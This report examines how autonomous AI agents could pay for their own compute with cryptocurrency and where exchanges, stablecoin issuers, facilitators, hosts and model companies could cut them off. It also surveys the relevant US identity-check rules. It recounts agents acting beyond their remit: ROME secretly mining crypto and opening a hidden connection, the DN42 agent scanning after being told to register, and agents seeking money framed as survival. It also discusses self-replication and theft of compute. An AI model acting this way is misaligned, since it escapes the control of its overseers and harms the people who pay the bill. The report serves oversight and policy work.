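# Cutting off compute to autonomous AI agents that pay with cryptocurrency

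## How an agent pays for its own compute, and where the payment chain can be cut

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools so that it can carry out tasks over many steps with little or no human direction. A person or company usually pays for its compute, the processing power it runs on, by card or invoice. A self-funding agent controls money and buys its own compute. Cryptocurrency makes this fairly easy because software can hold and send it without a bank account. If the owner of such an agent stops paying or loses control of it, the agent may keep running until its money runs out, unless someone else stops it.

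An agent can buy compute as hosting or as inference, and the choice determines which suppliers it depends on. Hosting means renting a server on which the buyer can run any software. Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, and the companies that operate models often sell it by the request.

### One purchase, step by step

An agent's money sits in a cryptocurrency wallet, which is essentially an address that anybody may know and a secret key that authorises payments from it. In a self-custodial wallet, whoever holds the secret key controls the funds, with no company in between. Creating one requires no application or proof of identity, so a program can do it as easily as a person can.

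The wallet then needs funds. The owner may buy coins on an exchange, a business that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other cryptocurrency, and send them to the wallet. The agent may also earn coins by selling a service or by trading. Usually, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, a developer gives the agent an allowance in stablecoins, and the agent spends it without asking a person to approve each purchase. A stablecoin is a crypto token that a company issues and keeps worth one unit of ordinary money, usually a dollar. Agents mostly use USDC, which the American company Circle issues. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, attributes the preference for stablecoins to agents' need to know what a purchase will cost, since the value of coins such as bitcoin changes too much for that.

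To pay, the agent's software signs a transfer with the secret key and submits it to a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Once the ledger records the transfer, the payer cannot reverse it. The host or model company may take stablecoins directly or use a payment processor, which accepts the crypto and pays the seller in ordinary money. The host then provides login details for a server, or the model company provides an API key, a secret code that gives software access to a paid online service and identifies the account to bill.

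The whole payment chain has to work repeatedly to keep an agent running, because servers are rented by the hour or month and prepaid inference balances run down with use. A block at any link can therefore take effect at the next payment, even if it came too late to stop the first.

### Paying by the web request

A newer protocol, x402, shortens the payment chain. The American exchange Coinbase built it in May 2025 on status code 402, "Payment Required", which is part of HTTP, the rules by which browsers and servers exchange data. The code had existed since 1997, but for decades almost nobody used it.

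*x402 payments*, from the Coinbase-incubated blockchain Base, describes the payment sequence from the agent's side. The agent sends an ordinary request to a paid service. The server sends back code 402 with the price, the token it accepts and the blockchain to use. The agent's wallet signs a payment and resends the request with the signature attached. The server checks and settles the payment, usually through a third party called a facilitator, and returns the data, all within seconds. The facilitator submits the signed authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network's fee on the agent's behalf.

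Cloudflare's *x402* notes that clients can pay this way without accounts, sessions or API keys. This makes an agent harder to cut off, because the seller has no customer file to consult and no key to revoke. The seller can still refuse payments from a particular address, but the agent can replace that address for free.

The facilitator is a new party that could refuse a payment, and the business is concentrated. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the largest facilitator handled 63.5% of x402 payments on Base and 67.7% on Solana, another blockchain. Circle, the issuer of USDC, runs two facilitators. It is unclear how much control this gives, because Coinbase describes the facilitator as an optional service.

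### How much agents buy

Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain data, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Grigera Naón reports that more than 87% of these payments were for less than ten cents. Inference was the largest category of purchase, according to FintecDaily's account of the same study, *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

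I these numbers measured demand, agents would already be established customers for compute.

The number of payments is a poor guide to that, because a wallet paying itself looks much like one paying a stranger on the ledger. The facilitator also covers the network fee, so inflating the count costs almost nothing.

Ling and colleagues tried to separate genuine trade from manufactured payments. They examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base over the 280 days to 23 June 2026, a total of 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. They grouped wallets that shared a source of funds and checked whether money ever reached anyone outside the group. For 21.2% of the payments, it provably did not. Three wallets that did little except pay themselves in November 2025 account for some 27 million of these. A further 63.8% stayed inside a linked group without forming a complete loop, which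 could be padding or the internal bookkeeping of a platform that manages wallets for real users. The remaining 15% went to somebody outside any group the researchers could identify. They put genuine independent trade between $187,861, the sum that demonstrably reached a seller they could name, and $20.3 million, the sum they could not show to be manufactured. The range cannot be narrowed using the ledger alone.

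A real purchase need not come from an agent, either, because any script can make an x402 payment that leaves the same record. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, started from $52.7 million settled on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Of that, 7.5% met a loose test for agents, which required small payments of varying size. Only 0.6% met a strict test, which required the same pattern for months, plus either a listing in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. Those shares are very roughly $1.9 million and $150,000 over sixteen months. Hodge puts current agent spending at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

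The lower figures may well be too low for agents that buy their own compute. Hodge concedes that the tests classify an agent buying one service at one price as a plain script, and an agent that only buys inference from a single supplier could fit that description. The counts also omit payments made outside x402, such as stablecoins an agent sends directly to a host's payment processor. Still, other attempts to clean the data also reduce the totals sharply. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* cuts one 30-day total from a reported $24 million to $1.6 million, even though a16z crypto, as an investor, has good reason to prefer a larger number.

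Most of the wallets also seem to have a person funding them. About 90% of the active wallets that qualified for Chainalysis's comparison received another deposit within 30 days, which Grigera Naón interprets as developers paying for continuing work. An agent funded this way needs a large balance or an income to keep running after the deposits stop.

### Renting a model and running one

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes a chain of delegation with the agent in the middle. An institution gives the agent a task, the agent relies on suppliers such as a model and a wallet operator, and those suppliers may depend on cloud infrastructure that third parties control. The chain's length depends mainly on where the model runs.

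Many agents pay a model company for each request. The program that calls the tools and keeps track of the task can run separately on a small, cheap server. Such an agent depends on both the server host and the model company, and losing either one stops it, at least until it finds a replacement. The model company is better placed to notice trouble because it processes every request the agent makes to the model.

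Other agents run on downloaded weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some developers publish these, and anyone with a copy can run the model on a rented server with suitable chips. The agent then needs no inference supplier, so there is no API key to revoke, and the developer cannot withdraw a copy that has already been downloaded. The remaining supplier that could cut the agent off is the host, which rents out the machine and does not ordinarily see what the customer's software is doing on it. The agent's hosting bill is larger, because it has to keep renting a machine powerful enough to run the model.

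### Where the chain can be cut

A chokepoint is a step in the chain from wallet to running machine that a few identifiable parties control and can block. Five kinds of company control such a step.

| Link in the chain | Who controls it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Changing ordinary money into crypto, or back | Exchange | Turn away a customer, hold a withdrawal |
| Stablecoins in the wallet | Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the address |
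| Payment to the seller | Payment processor or x402 facilitator | Refuse to handle the payment |
| Rented server | Host | Turn away a customer, disconnect the machine |
| Rented model | Model company | Close the account, revoke the API key |

A token's issuer can freeze an address, which means using the token's software to stop that address from moving the issuer's tokens. Exchanges and hosts can refuse customers based on KYC ("know your customer") checks, which establish and record who a customer is before the company serves them. Governments mostly act by ordering these companies to refuse customers or freeze addresses. They can also organise a takedown, a coordinated seizure or disconnection of servers, domains or accounts.

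The table leaves out self-custodial wallets and the large blockchains. No company controls a self-custodial wallet, and the large blockchains have no central operator who could be given an order. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud service took down Coinbase and several other crypto platforms within minutes, but Wu points out that Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running.

Four tests help to compare the chokepoints:

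- **Coverage** is how much of the market a chokepoint reaches. A freeze on USDC covers nearly all x402 spending, because 99.6% of the money in Hodge's data settled in that one token. It does nothing about an agent that holds bitcoin.
- **Speed** is how fast it acts. The median new wallet in the Chainalysis data made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, so a freeze that takes a week to arrange may find the address empty.
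- **Durability** is how long the effect lasts. The usual threat to it is displacement, the move of blocked activity to another provider, token or country.
- **Collateral cost** is whom else the measure harms. A host that refused all crypto payments would lose lawful customers along with any agents.

### Where the idea of chokepoints comes from

The idea behind this approach comes from international relations. In their article on "weaponized interdependence", Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that large networks tend to grow unevenly until a few hubs have far more connections than anyone else, contrary to the view that globalisation spreads power out. A state with authority over the hubs can watch what flows through them (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off from the flow (the "chokepoint effect").

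To use a hub on its territory, a state also needs domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders, and the authors' two cases differed in this respect. In financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could both monitor the network and cut others off from it. On the internet, the United States could compel hub companies to hand over information, but it lacked institutions that would let it demand that other states be cut off. An agent's supply chain runs through both kinds of network. If the comparison holds, the legal power to block is probably stronger over payments than over servers, although disconnecting one customer's server is a much smaller step than cutting off a country.

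The older view that Farrell and Newman opposed still has some force here. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom they cite, expected networks to have several hubs, and expected lopsided dependence to fade as new connections filled the gaps. For agents, that would mean activity moving elsewhere, because the more often a hub blocks people, the more reason they have to build a way around it.

In September 2025, Denton applied the argument to AI in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish views that are not necessarily the Bank's. Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank, observes that much AI regulation focuses on the chips used to train models and so does little to control what a finished model does later. Access to money makes a finished model more capable, since an agent with funds can hire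 people or buy computing to copy itself. Institutions can measure, detect and withhold that access. Denton calls the resulting policy "reversible unhobbling", which means giving agents access to money, keeping the power to withdraw it, and relaxing the rules if the fears prove overstated.

The post lists five possible rules: mandatory registration of wallets that agents control, tighter management of API access, limits on how much these wallets can spend and on what, procedures for flagging unusual transactions, and powers prepared in advance to deny agents service in high-risk situations. Denton does not expect perfect enforcement and thinks enough friction would be sufficient. But most of these rules work only if someone can tell which wallets belong to agents. At present that depends largely on owners disclosing it, and Hodge reports that most owners do not use the public registries.

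Denton gives two answers to the objection that an agent could avoid banks by using crypto. The first is that most economic activity still involves ordinary money at some point, so the exchange of crypto for ordinary money can still be controlled. This is the weaker answer for a self-funding agent, because an agent that earns stablecoins and pays a host that accepts them may never need an exchange, though the host might. The second is that crypto networks will develop their own hubs, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers. The x402 data support this so far, since one token carries almost all the money and one facilitator on each main blockchain handles most of the payments.

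### What crypto adds, and what it leaves alone

Marino and Juels (2026) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that crypto gives agents powers that a bank account would not, and they trace those powers to four properties of blockchains. The first is sovereignty, which means that no bank or government can halt a payment. The second is immutability, which means that nobody can reverse one. The third is pseudonymity, which means that the ledger shows addresses instead of names. Users can further hide who paid whom with a mixer, a service or program that pools many users' coins. The fourth is that strangers can trade without trusting each other, because a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, can release the money automatically once the seller has delivered.

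Marino and Juels describe three kinds of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Autonomy means that nobody can stop the agent's transactions. Anonymity means that nobody can trace them to the agent or tell that an agent made them. Automaticity means that the agent can easily find suppliers, including honest sellers of compute who don't know they are dealing with an AI agent. Because money buys servers, Marino and Juels see access to crypto as a step towards self-replication, an agent's ability to set up copies of itself. They note that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has included setting up a Bitcoin wallet among its tasks.

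The paper first states its claim about sovereignty too strongly. It says that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen, but a few paragraphs later it acknowledges that stablecoin issuers can freeze and even confiscate funds. Both statements can be true if the first applies to coins without an issuer, such as bitcoin, and the second to stablecoins such as USDC, which agents currently use for almost all their spending. The paper also grants that exchanges and companies that hold keys for their customers offer some control, but it predicts that a capable agent will learn to avoid them. It gives no measurements of how often agents manage this.

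*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a long survey that Juels co-edited, offered a reply from within the same research community in August 2026. It lists the idea that a wallet lets an agent "survive" on its own as a common misconception, and it separates two meanings of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, without following a fixed script, and modern agents have a good deal of it. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet adds nothing to intelligence autonomy. It does not supply execution autonomy either, because whoever runs the server or the model can still switch the agent off. A wallet does provide automation, since the agent can pay without a person approving each payment, but ordinary financial systems can offer that too.

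The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Marino and Juels are mostly concerned with the payment, while Allen and colleagues focus on the machine and accept that blockchain payments resist censorship better than centralised ones. An agent whose money nobody can freeze or seize still needs a computer, and most computers for rent belong to companies that can disconnect them. The exception is peer-to-peer compute markets, where many separate owners rent out their own hardware.

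The survey's reply works best when the person who can shut the agent off knows about it and wants to do so. An owner who has lost control of the agent may want it off but lack the password. A host can shut it off, but a self-funding agent can look like any other customer who pays on time. Marino and Juels's point about unwitting suppliers therefore still holds. Before a host can disconnect an agent, it has to find out which customer is an agent, or at least who is responsible for the account.

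## What agents have done about money and servers so far

In three of the best-known cases of agents getting into trouble over money or servers, all from 2026, the agents ran on machines that somebody else was already paying for. None of them bought compute with crypto. Developers have also built projects to let agents support themselves. One of these, Sigil Wen's Automaton, is designed to buy compute with crypto without human approval, though a person provides the initial money.

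### Three incidents from 2026

In March 2026, a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba described an agent called ROME that had tried to mine cryptocurrency during training. Mining means doing the calculations that keep some blockchains running, in return for new coins. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the agent also opened a hidden connection from the training system to an outside computer, and the team said no prompt had asked for either action. The mining set off internal security alarms. The researchers then tightened restrictions on the model and changed its training to prevent a repeat.

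ROME was trying to make money using its developers' machines. It didn't have to buy compute, as a self-funding agent would, and nothing in the account suggests that it ever held any coins or spent them on a server. "Freed itself" seems too strong, because the team could still restrict the agent once they knew what it was doing. ROME did start on a way to make money that nobody had suggested to it, though why it did so is unknown.

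The second incident involved DN42, a hobby network whose members practise the techniques that run the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reports that on 9 May 2026 an account there introduced itself as a "friendly AI agent" whose user wanted it to join the network and compile an index of it. It asked the administrators to register it and mentioned a deadline the following week, when its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire. The administrators told it to read the registration guide. The agent set up AWS servers to scan the network anyway, and its operator shut it down after 24 hours and faced a bill of $6,531.30.

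This agent spent its operator's money through an ordinary cloud account. AWS usually bills customers after they have used the servers, so there was no balance to run out. An agent paying in advance from a wallet holding $200 could have lost only $200. In that respect, a crypto wallet is safer than a company account. The agent may not have run up the whole bill by itself. Lan Tian also describes efforts to mislead the agent and to waste its outgoing traffic, for which AWS charges. One person in the network's chat room doubted that an agent had written the first message and thought it sounded like a scam.

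In September, Tangermann (2026) reported a third incident in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*. The news site Futurism had received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from AI agents asking for money. They said they were agents of iLands, a company that calls itself a "user-generated agent network". Many offered to write articles for a fee. One agent, named Yun, had a profile picture that appeared to show a child. It wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform and that its service listing had attracted no orders in 26 days. It said every action used up an internal budget, which made looking for work "a survival mechanic".

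Yun had sold nothing when it wrote its plea. Its budget was internal to the platform, so it had no server bill of its own to pay. iLands presumably supplied the compute and could top up the budget or cut it off at any time. The plea is weak evidence that the underlying model cared about being shut down, because the idea may have come from whoever wrote Yun's instructions.

More seriously, some agents broke into other people's systems or out of their own test environments in 2026. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes both from full escape, which remains hypothetical but may be close. An agent that has broken out of a test may still be running on its developer's machines, in which case the developer can switch it off without blocking any cryptocurrency wallet.

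### Projects meant to pay their own way

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a crypto wallet, is probably the most famous agent with money. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand developer, launched it in 2024, and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin that year. Its holdings then grew into the millions of dollars after it promoted a memecoin that an admirer had created. Memecoins are tokens that people trade mostly as a joke or a gamble. Ayrey continued to supervise the chatbot and arrange the computing it ran on, so it did not buy its own compute unaided.

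*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts Truth Terminal as a partial example of an agent that supports itself, and also mentions Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents reproduce and compete. According to the paper, most such projects have only one way of making money, typically issuing memecoins, so a change in one platform's rules could end their income.

Automaton comes closer to the definition of a self-funding agent. Sigil Wen released it as open-source software in February 2026. Each copy pays for its server and model in stablecoins from its own wallet, and stops when the balance runs out. A copy that does well can start another and give it some money. A person still has to install the first copy, write its initial instructions and make the first deposit.

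Automaton is built to buy compute with crypto, and the purchases need no human help. Earning enough to replace somebody else's deposit is harder than spending it, and the software's design is no evidence that any copy has earned that much. Two months after Automaton's release, Qu and colleagues still wrote of the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents, which they attributed partly to the difficulty of making a profit.

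Who controls the money after launch also varies. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements between a developer and the copies of an agent:

- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns, so the developer has no hold over it.
- All copies share one wallet that the developer set up, and the developer can stop them by emptying it.
- Each copy has a private wallet but passes part of its surplus to a second one that it shares with the developer, rather like a tax.

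They expect the second and third arrangements to appear first, since both pay the developer. If they are right, many early self-funding agents will each have someone who profits from them, and a court could order that person to act. Under the second arrangement, that person could also cut off the money directly. An agent with a fully independent wallet would be harder to deal with, and the people most likely to release one are those who do not want the income, such as experimenters.

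### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without ongoing human involvement. They divide the path towards it into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts, compute and money that a sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its credentials |
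| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, buy services, and earn at least what it spends | The host shuts down the machine, whatever the agent's balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Set up new copies of itself on other machines and carry on there | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own code and tactics when conditions change | No single company or administrator can |

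ROME, the DN42 agent and Yun are all at level 1. So is Truth Terminal, because despite its wealth it relied on Ayrey for its computing. Automaton aims at level 2 and has some features of the higher levels, but a copy that runs on its owner's deposit does not qualify for level 2, even if it makes its own purchases. The repeated deposits that Chainalysis found in most active wallets suggest that agents in general also depend on outside money.

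Money stops being the main issue at level 2, where the agent has solved its funding problem but still depends on one machine, the weakness that Allen and colleagues pointed out. At level 3, disconnecting one machine is no longer enough to stop the agent, but each new machine requires another purchase. A well-funded agent that spreads by renting servers therefore deals with hosts and payment companies more often than one that stays on a single machine, and has more chances of being refused.

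Qu and colleagues argue that level 4 is a near-term possibility because its parts already exist: wallets, cloud servers that software can rent, ways of earning money online, and automated updates. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent has to keep all of these parts working together for months. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that small early errors build up over long tasks and that agents that modify themselves often break things that worked.

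### Whether an agent can cover its costs

An agent reaches level 2 when, over some period such as a week, its income can be expected to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues write the condition as a sum:

**expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries**

Inference includes chip rental if the agent runs its own model. Tools are other paid services the agent uses, and cloud means the server and storage. Transactions are the fees for moving crypto, and retries are the money spent on failed attempts that have to be repeated.

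The rough example below combines two figures from the paper. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported in 2026 that its M2.5 model could run for about a dollar an hour under some configurations. A developer named Benavides reported in 2025 that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. The example assumes that the agent runs round the clock and that the server, tools and retries cost modest amounts.

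| Item | Dollars per week |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 200 |
| Inference, 168 hours at $1 | 168 |
| Small server (assumed) | 5 |
| Tools (assumed) | 5 |
| Transaction fees, if a facilitator covers them | 0 |
| Retries, at 10% of inference (assumed) | 17 |
| Surplus | 5 |

The agent barely breaks even. If retries came to 20% of inference instead of 10%, it would lose about $12 a week. If it ran its own model on a rented machine at $2 an hour, the machine alone would cost $336 a week. Halving the price of inference would raise the surplus to about $98, and Qu and colleagues expect prices to keep falling. An agent that could do the same work in half the hours would gain about as much.

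The revenue figure is the least reliable number in the table because it is one person's report of one week. Such income may not last once a platform or its readers lose interest in the posts. A platform also paid the money, presumably to an account in a person's name, so someone would have had to transfer it to an agent's wallet. By contrast, Yun was seeking $20, which would keep an agent running for 20 hours at a dollar an hour.

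Breaking even on average is also not enough for an agent to survive, because hosts want to be paid on time and earnings arrive unevenly. With a surplus of $5 a week, an agent would need more than eight months of good weeks to make up for one week without income. Such an agent needs savings, which Qu and colleagues acknowledge by including reserves in their description of how it would manage its money.

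The paper cites the Remote Labor Index, a test in which agents attempt complete freelance projects such as game development and architectural design. In 2025, the best agents succeeded at about 2.5% of them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that score is better treated as a floor than as a measure of what agents can earn now. Even a higher score would not show that agents can make a profit, because an agent may finish a job and still spend more on inference than the customer pays. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive test measures revenue and cost together.

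An agent may not need to be good at everything to support itself. It could survive on one narrow kind of work, or run only when there is something profitable to do. Poor scores on broad tests of freelance work therefore cannot rule out self-funding agents. This reasoning also suggests that the first ones will be small and specialised, and will spend very little.

An agent can also run for a long time without breaking even if it starts with enough money. At the costs in the table, $10,000 would keep an agent with no income running for about a year. A million dollars, less than Truth Terminal's holdings at their height, would last nearly a century. For an agent that has lost its owner, the wallet balance may therefore matter more than earning power, and freezing that balance would stop the agent much sooner than banning its business would.

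Hodge estimates that agents spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. At the costs above, that would support between 6 and 13 agents of this kind if they spent all of it on keeping themselves running. Payments outside x402 could raise the number, but there is no sign so far of a large population of agents covering their own costs.

### Stealing compute instead of buying it

The main limit of payment controls is that they work only on agents that pay for compute, and improving the controls can't change that. An agent that takes over somebody else's computer or uses a stolen API key makes no payment that an exchange, stablecoin issuer or payment processor could refuse, and the victim gets the bill. A host or model company can still cut off the misused account, but only after somebody notices the misuse.

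An agent that steals coins and then rents a server with them still has to go through the payment chain, where companies can block it like any other customer.

Recent research makes the theft of compute a more serious prospect. In May 2026, Palisade Research reported that AI agents could install working copies of a downloadable model on vulnerable test machines without human help. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 81% of attempts. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, estimated that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across household devices. They would spread slowly, but there would be no central point at which to shut them down.

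Neither result came from an agent surviving on the open internet, where machines differ and their owners may fight back. But an agent of either kind would pay no rent. It would buy compute mainly to get better hardware, since household devices can run only small models and the powerful chips that larger ones need are mostly in data centres. Controls on payment may therefore do more to limit how capable an independent agent becomes than to prevent one from existing.

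A December 2026 TechCrunch article, cited by Сизов (2026) under the Ukrainian title *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень*, argues that finding and paying for compute may be what now holds rogue agents back. In 2023, METR judged that agents were unlikely to spread on their own in the near future because models struggled with long, multi-step tasks. As models get better at such tasks, that obstacle shrinks, but agents still have to pay for compute.

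RepliBench, a set of tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers four things an agent would need to do to replicate itself: copy a model's weights, obtain money and compute, get the copy working on new servers, and keep the process going. Paying for compute was among the hardest, because renting servers required both a means of payment and identity checks that the models of the time could not pass.

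Those models are now old. TechCrunch notes that Claude Opus 4, released less than a year before Opus 4.6, scored only 6% on Palisade's test. If agents have improved as quickly at obtaining compute, the RepliBench result overstates the obstacle. The researchers in the article expect money and identity checks mainly to delay agents.

At least one AI agent has already been used to try to steal compute. In early December, the AI search company Perplexity reported that an autonomous AI hacker had spent two weeks trying to steal the company's access to Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells the use of leading models. The attempt failed. TechCrunch presents the agent as acting under human direction, so this was not an agent trying to keep itself running. It shows that people who run agents may prefer stealing compute to paying for it, even when they could presumably open their own account.

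Matthew Gray, who studies technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be most plausible inside the AI companies themselves. The hardware and the credentials for using it are already there, and the models work well in that environment. An agent that stayed inside its developer's systems would not need a wallet or a host. ROME's attempt at mining was a small example of this kind of misuse, and the team discovered it through security alarms unrelated to payments.

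## Identity checks at cloud and hosting companies

An agent that pays for its compute has to become a customer of a hosting company, which can refuse it. US law does not generally require hosts to verify their customers' identities. The Commerce Department proposed such a requirement in January 2024 but has not adopted it. In November 2026 it issued a different rule, on remote access to advanced chips, which mainly concerns Chinese companies renting very large amounts of compute. Most hosts therefore decide how much to check based on their business interests.

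### What a host can see

Opening an account usually takes an email address, often a phone number, and a way to pay. If the customer pays by card, the host can rely on the bank for much of the identity check, because the bank has already established who the cardholder is. A host that bills at the end of the month also has a reason to know who its customer is, since it may have to pursue them for the money. Advance payment in crypto removes both the bank's check and this incentive, because the host gets a wallet address instead of a name and has the money before it provides anything. Some hosts ask for a passport or company papers anyway, particularly when a new customer wants many powerful chips. Others limit how much new customers can rent until they have paid a few bills.

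Once the server is running, the host can see where the customer logs in from, how heavily the server is used, how much data it sends and to which addresses. These signals don't reliably distinguish a self-funding agent from an ordinary customer. A small server that sends requests to a model company all day could belong to any business with a chatbot, and many ordinary customers run rented chips around the clock. Regular payments from a crypto wallet are not suspicious either at a host that advertises crypto payments.

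Hosts often learn of trouble from abuse reports, complaints from people whose systems a server has scanned, spammed or attacked. An agent that scans other people's networks, as the one on DN42 did, is likely to attract some, but one that earned its server rent by writing blog posts might never do so.

A host can act within minutes of a complaint. It may first email the customer or cut the machine's network connection, then switch the machine off but keep the disk for a while in case of a mistake. If an agent has only one machine, the shutdown stops the program and may also cut off access to its money, because the wallet's secret key may well be on the same disk. If the owner or another copy of the agent also has the key, either can pay a different host the same day.

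### From a 2023 idea to the 2024 proposal

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for KYC at compute providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They were concerned about companies training the most capable models, and about foreign customers renting chips that export controls stopped them from buying. They proposed that the US government set a compute threshold and adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would check customers above the threshold, report any that seemed high-risk, and keep records. Egan and Heim argued that renting out compute is easier to control than selling chips, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend access at any time. They also wanted other countries to adopt similar schemes.

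A self-funding agent on a small server would be far below their threshold, which they set high to spare customers who were not developing frontier models. Their point about suspension applies equally to small customers, but only if the host has a reason to look at them.

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, out of concern that foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI told the department to cover foreign resellers and large training runs too. The department combined the two orders' requirements in a rule it proposed on 29 January 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text.

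The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", which is essentially hosting, whether the customer gets a whole machine or a share of one. Free trials are included. Any American company offering it would need a written customer identification program and would have to make sure that its foreign resellers had one.

A provider would first establish whether the customer and each of its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner is anybody who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners claimed to be American, the provider would need to make reasonable efforts to check this, but the rest of the rule would not apply to the account if it was true.

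Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect a name, an address, the place where the customer would use the service, an email address, a phone number, and the means and source of payment, which for crypto payments could be the wallet address. It would also record the IP addresses the customer logged in from. It would then check the customer's identity using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. The provider's procedures would have to specify when to refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks continued, and when to close an account if the provider could not verify its owner. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

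The wallet address may be the most useful of these items against an agent. An investigator who knew which wallet a runaway agent was using could ask hosts whether that wallet had paid for a server. But agents can change wallets at no cost, and a host that uses a payment processor may know only that the processor paid.

A provider could avoid the identity checks by showing the department that it had a good program for deterring abuse. The provider would look for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or complaints, and could respond by monitoring the account, contacting the customer, accepting only trusted methods of payment, or closing the account. The department would also consider whether the provider cooperated with the police and shared threat information with other hosts. An exempt provider would know less about its customers' identities but might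 monitor American accounts as well as foreign ones. However, the warning signs concern malicious activity online, so an agent that merely kept paying for its hosting would not show them.

Providers would also have to report foreign customers who might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the duty would apply if a provider knew of such a customer, or knew there was a high probability of one and chose not to find out. The models covered include ones that could evade human control by deception, which is close to what people fear from a runaway agent. But the duty concerns training a model, and a self-funding agent mostly runs one that somebody else trained.

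According to the law firm DWT, civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Deliberate violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. The department could also impose "special measures" restricting or banning service to particular foreign customers or countries linked to malicious activity.

None of this is in force. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) lists no later step. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks come mainly from Trump's 2021 order, so the department might be able to revive them separately.

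### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

American export controls previously did not cover cloud computing. The Commerce Department decided this in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent remote access to them in a data centre in another country.

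The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary elsewhere. Chips that run commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

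Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator that already has its chips must get a licence before it starts supplying more than this amount to the companies concerned. Operators that were already doing so had 90 days to get one, or until 17 February 2027.

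In practice, a data centre has to find out who owns its customers, directly and indirectly, and add up how much compute each corporate group uses.

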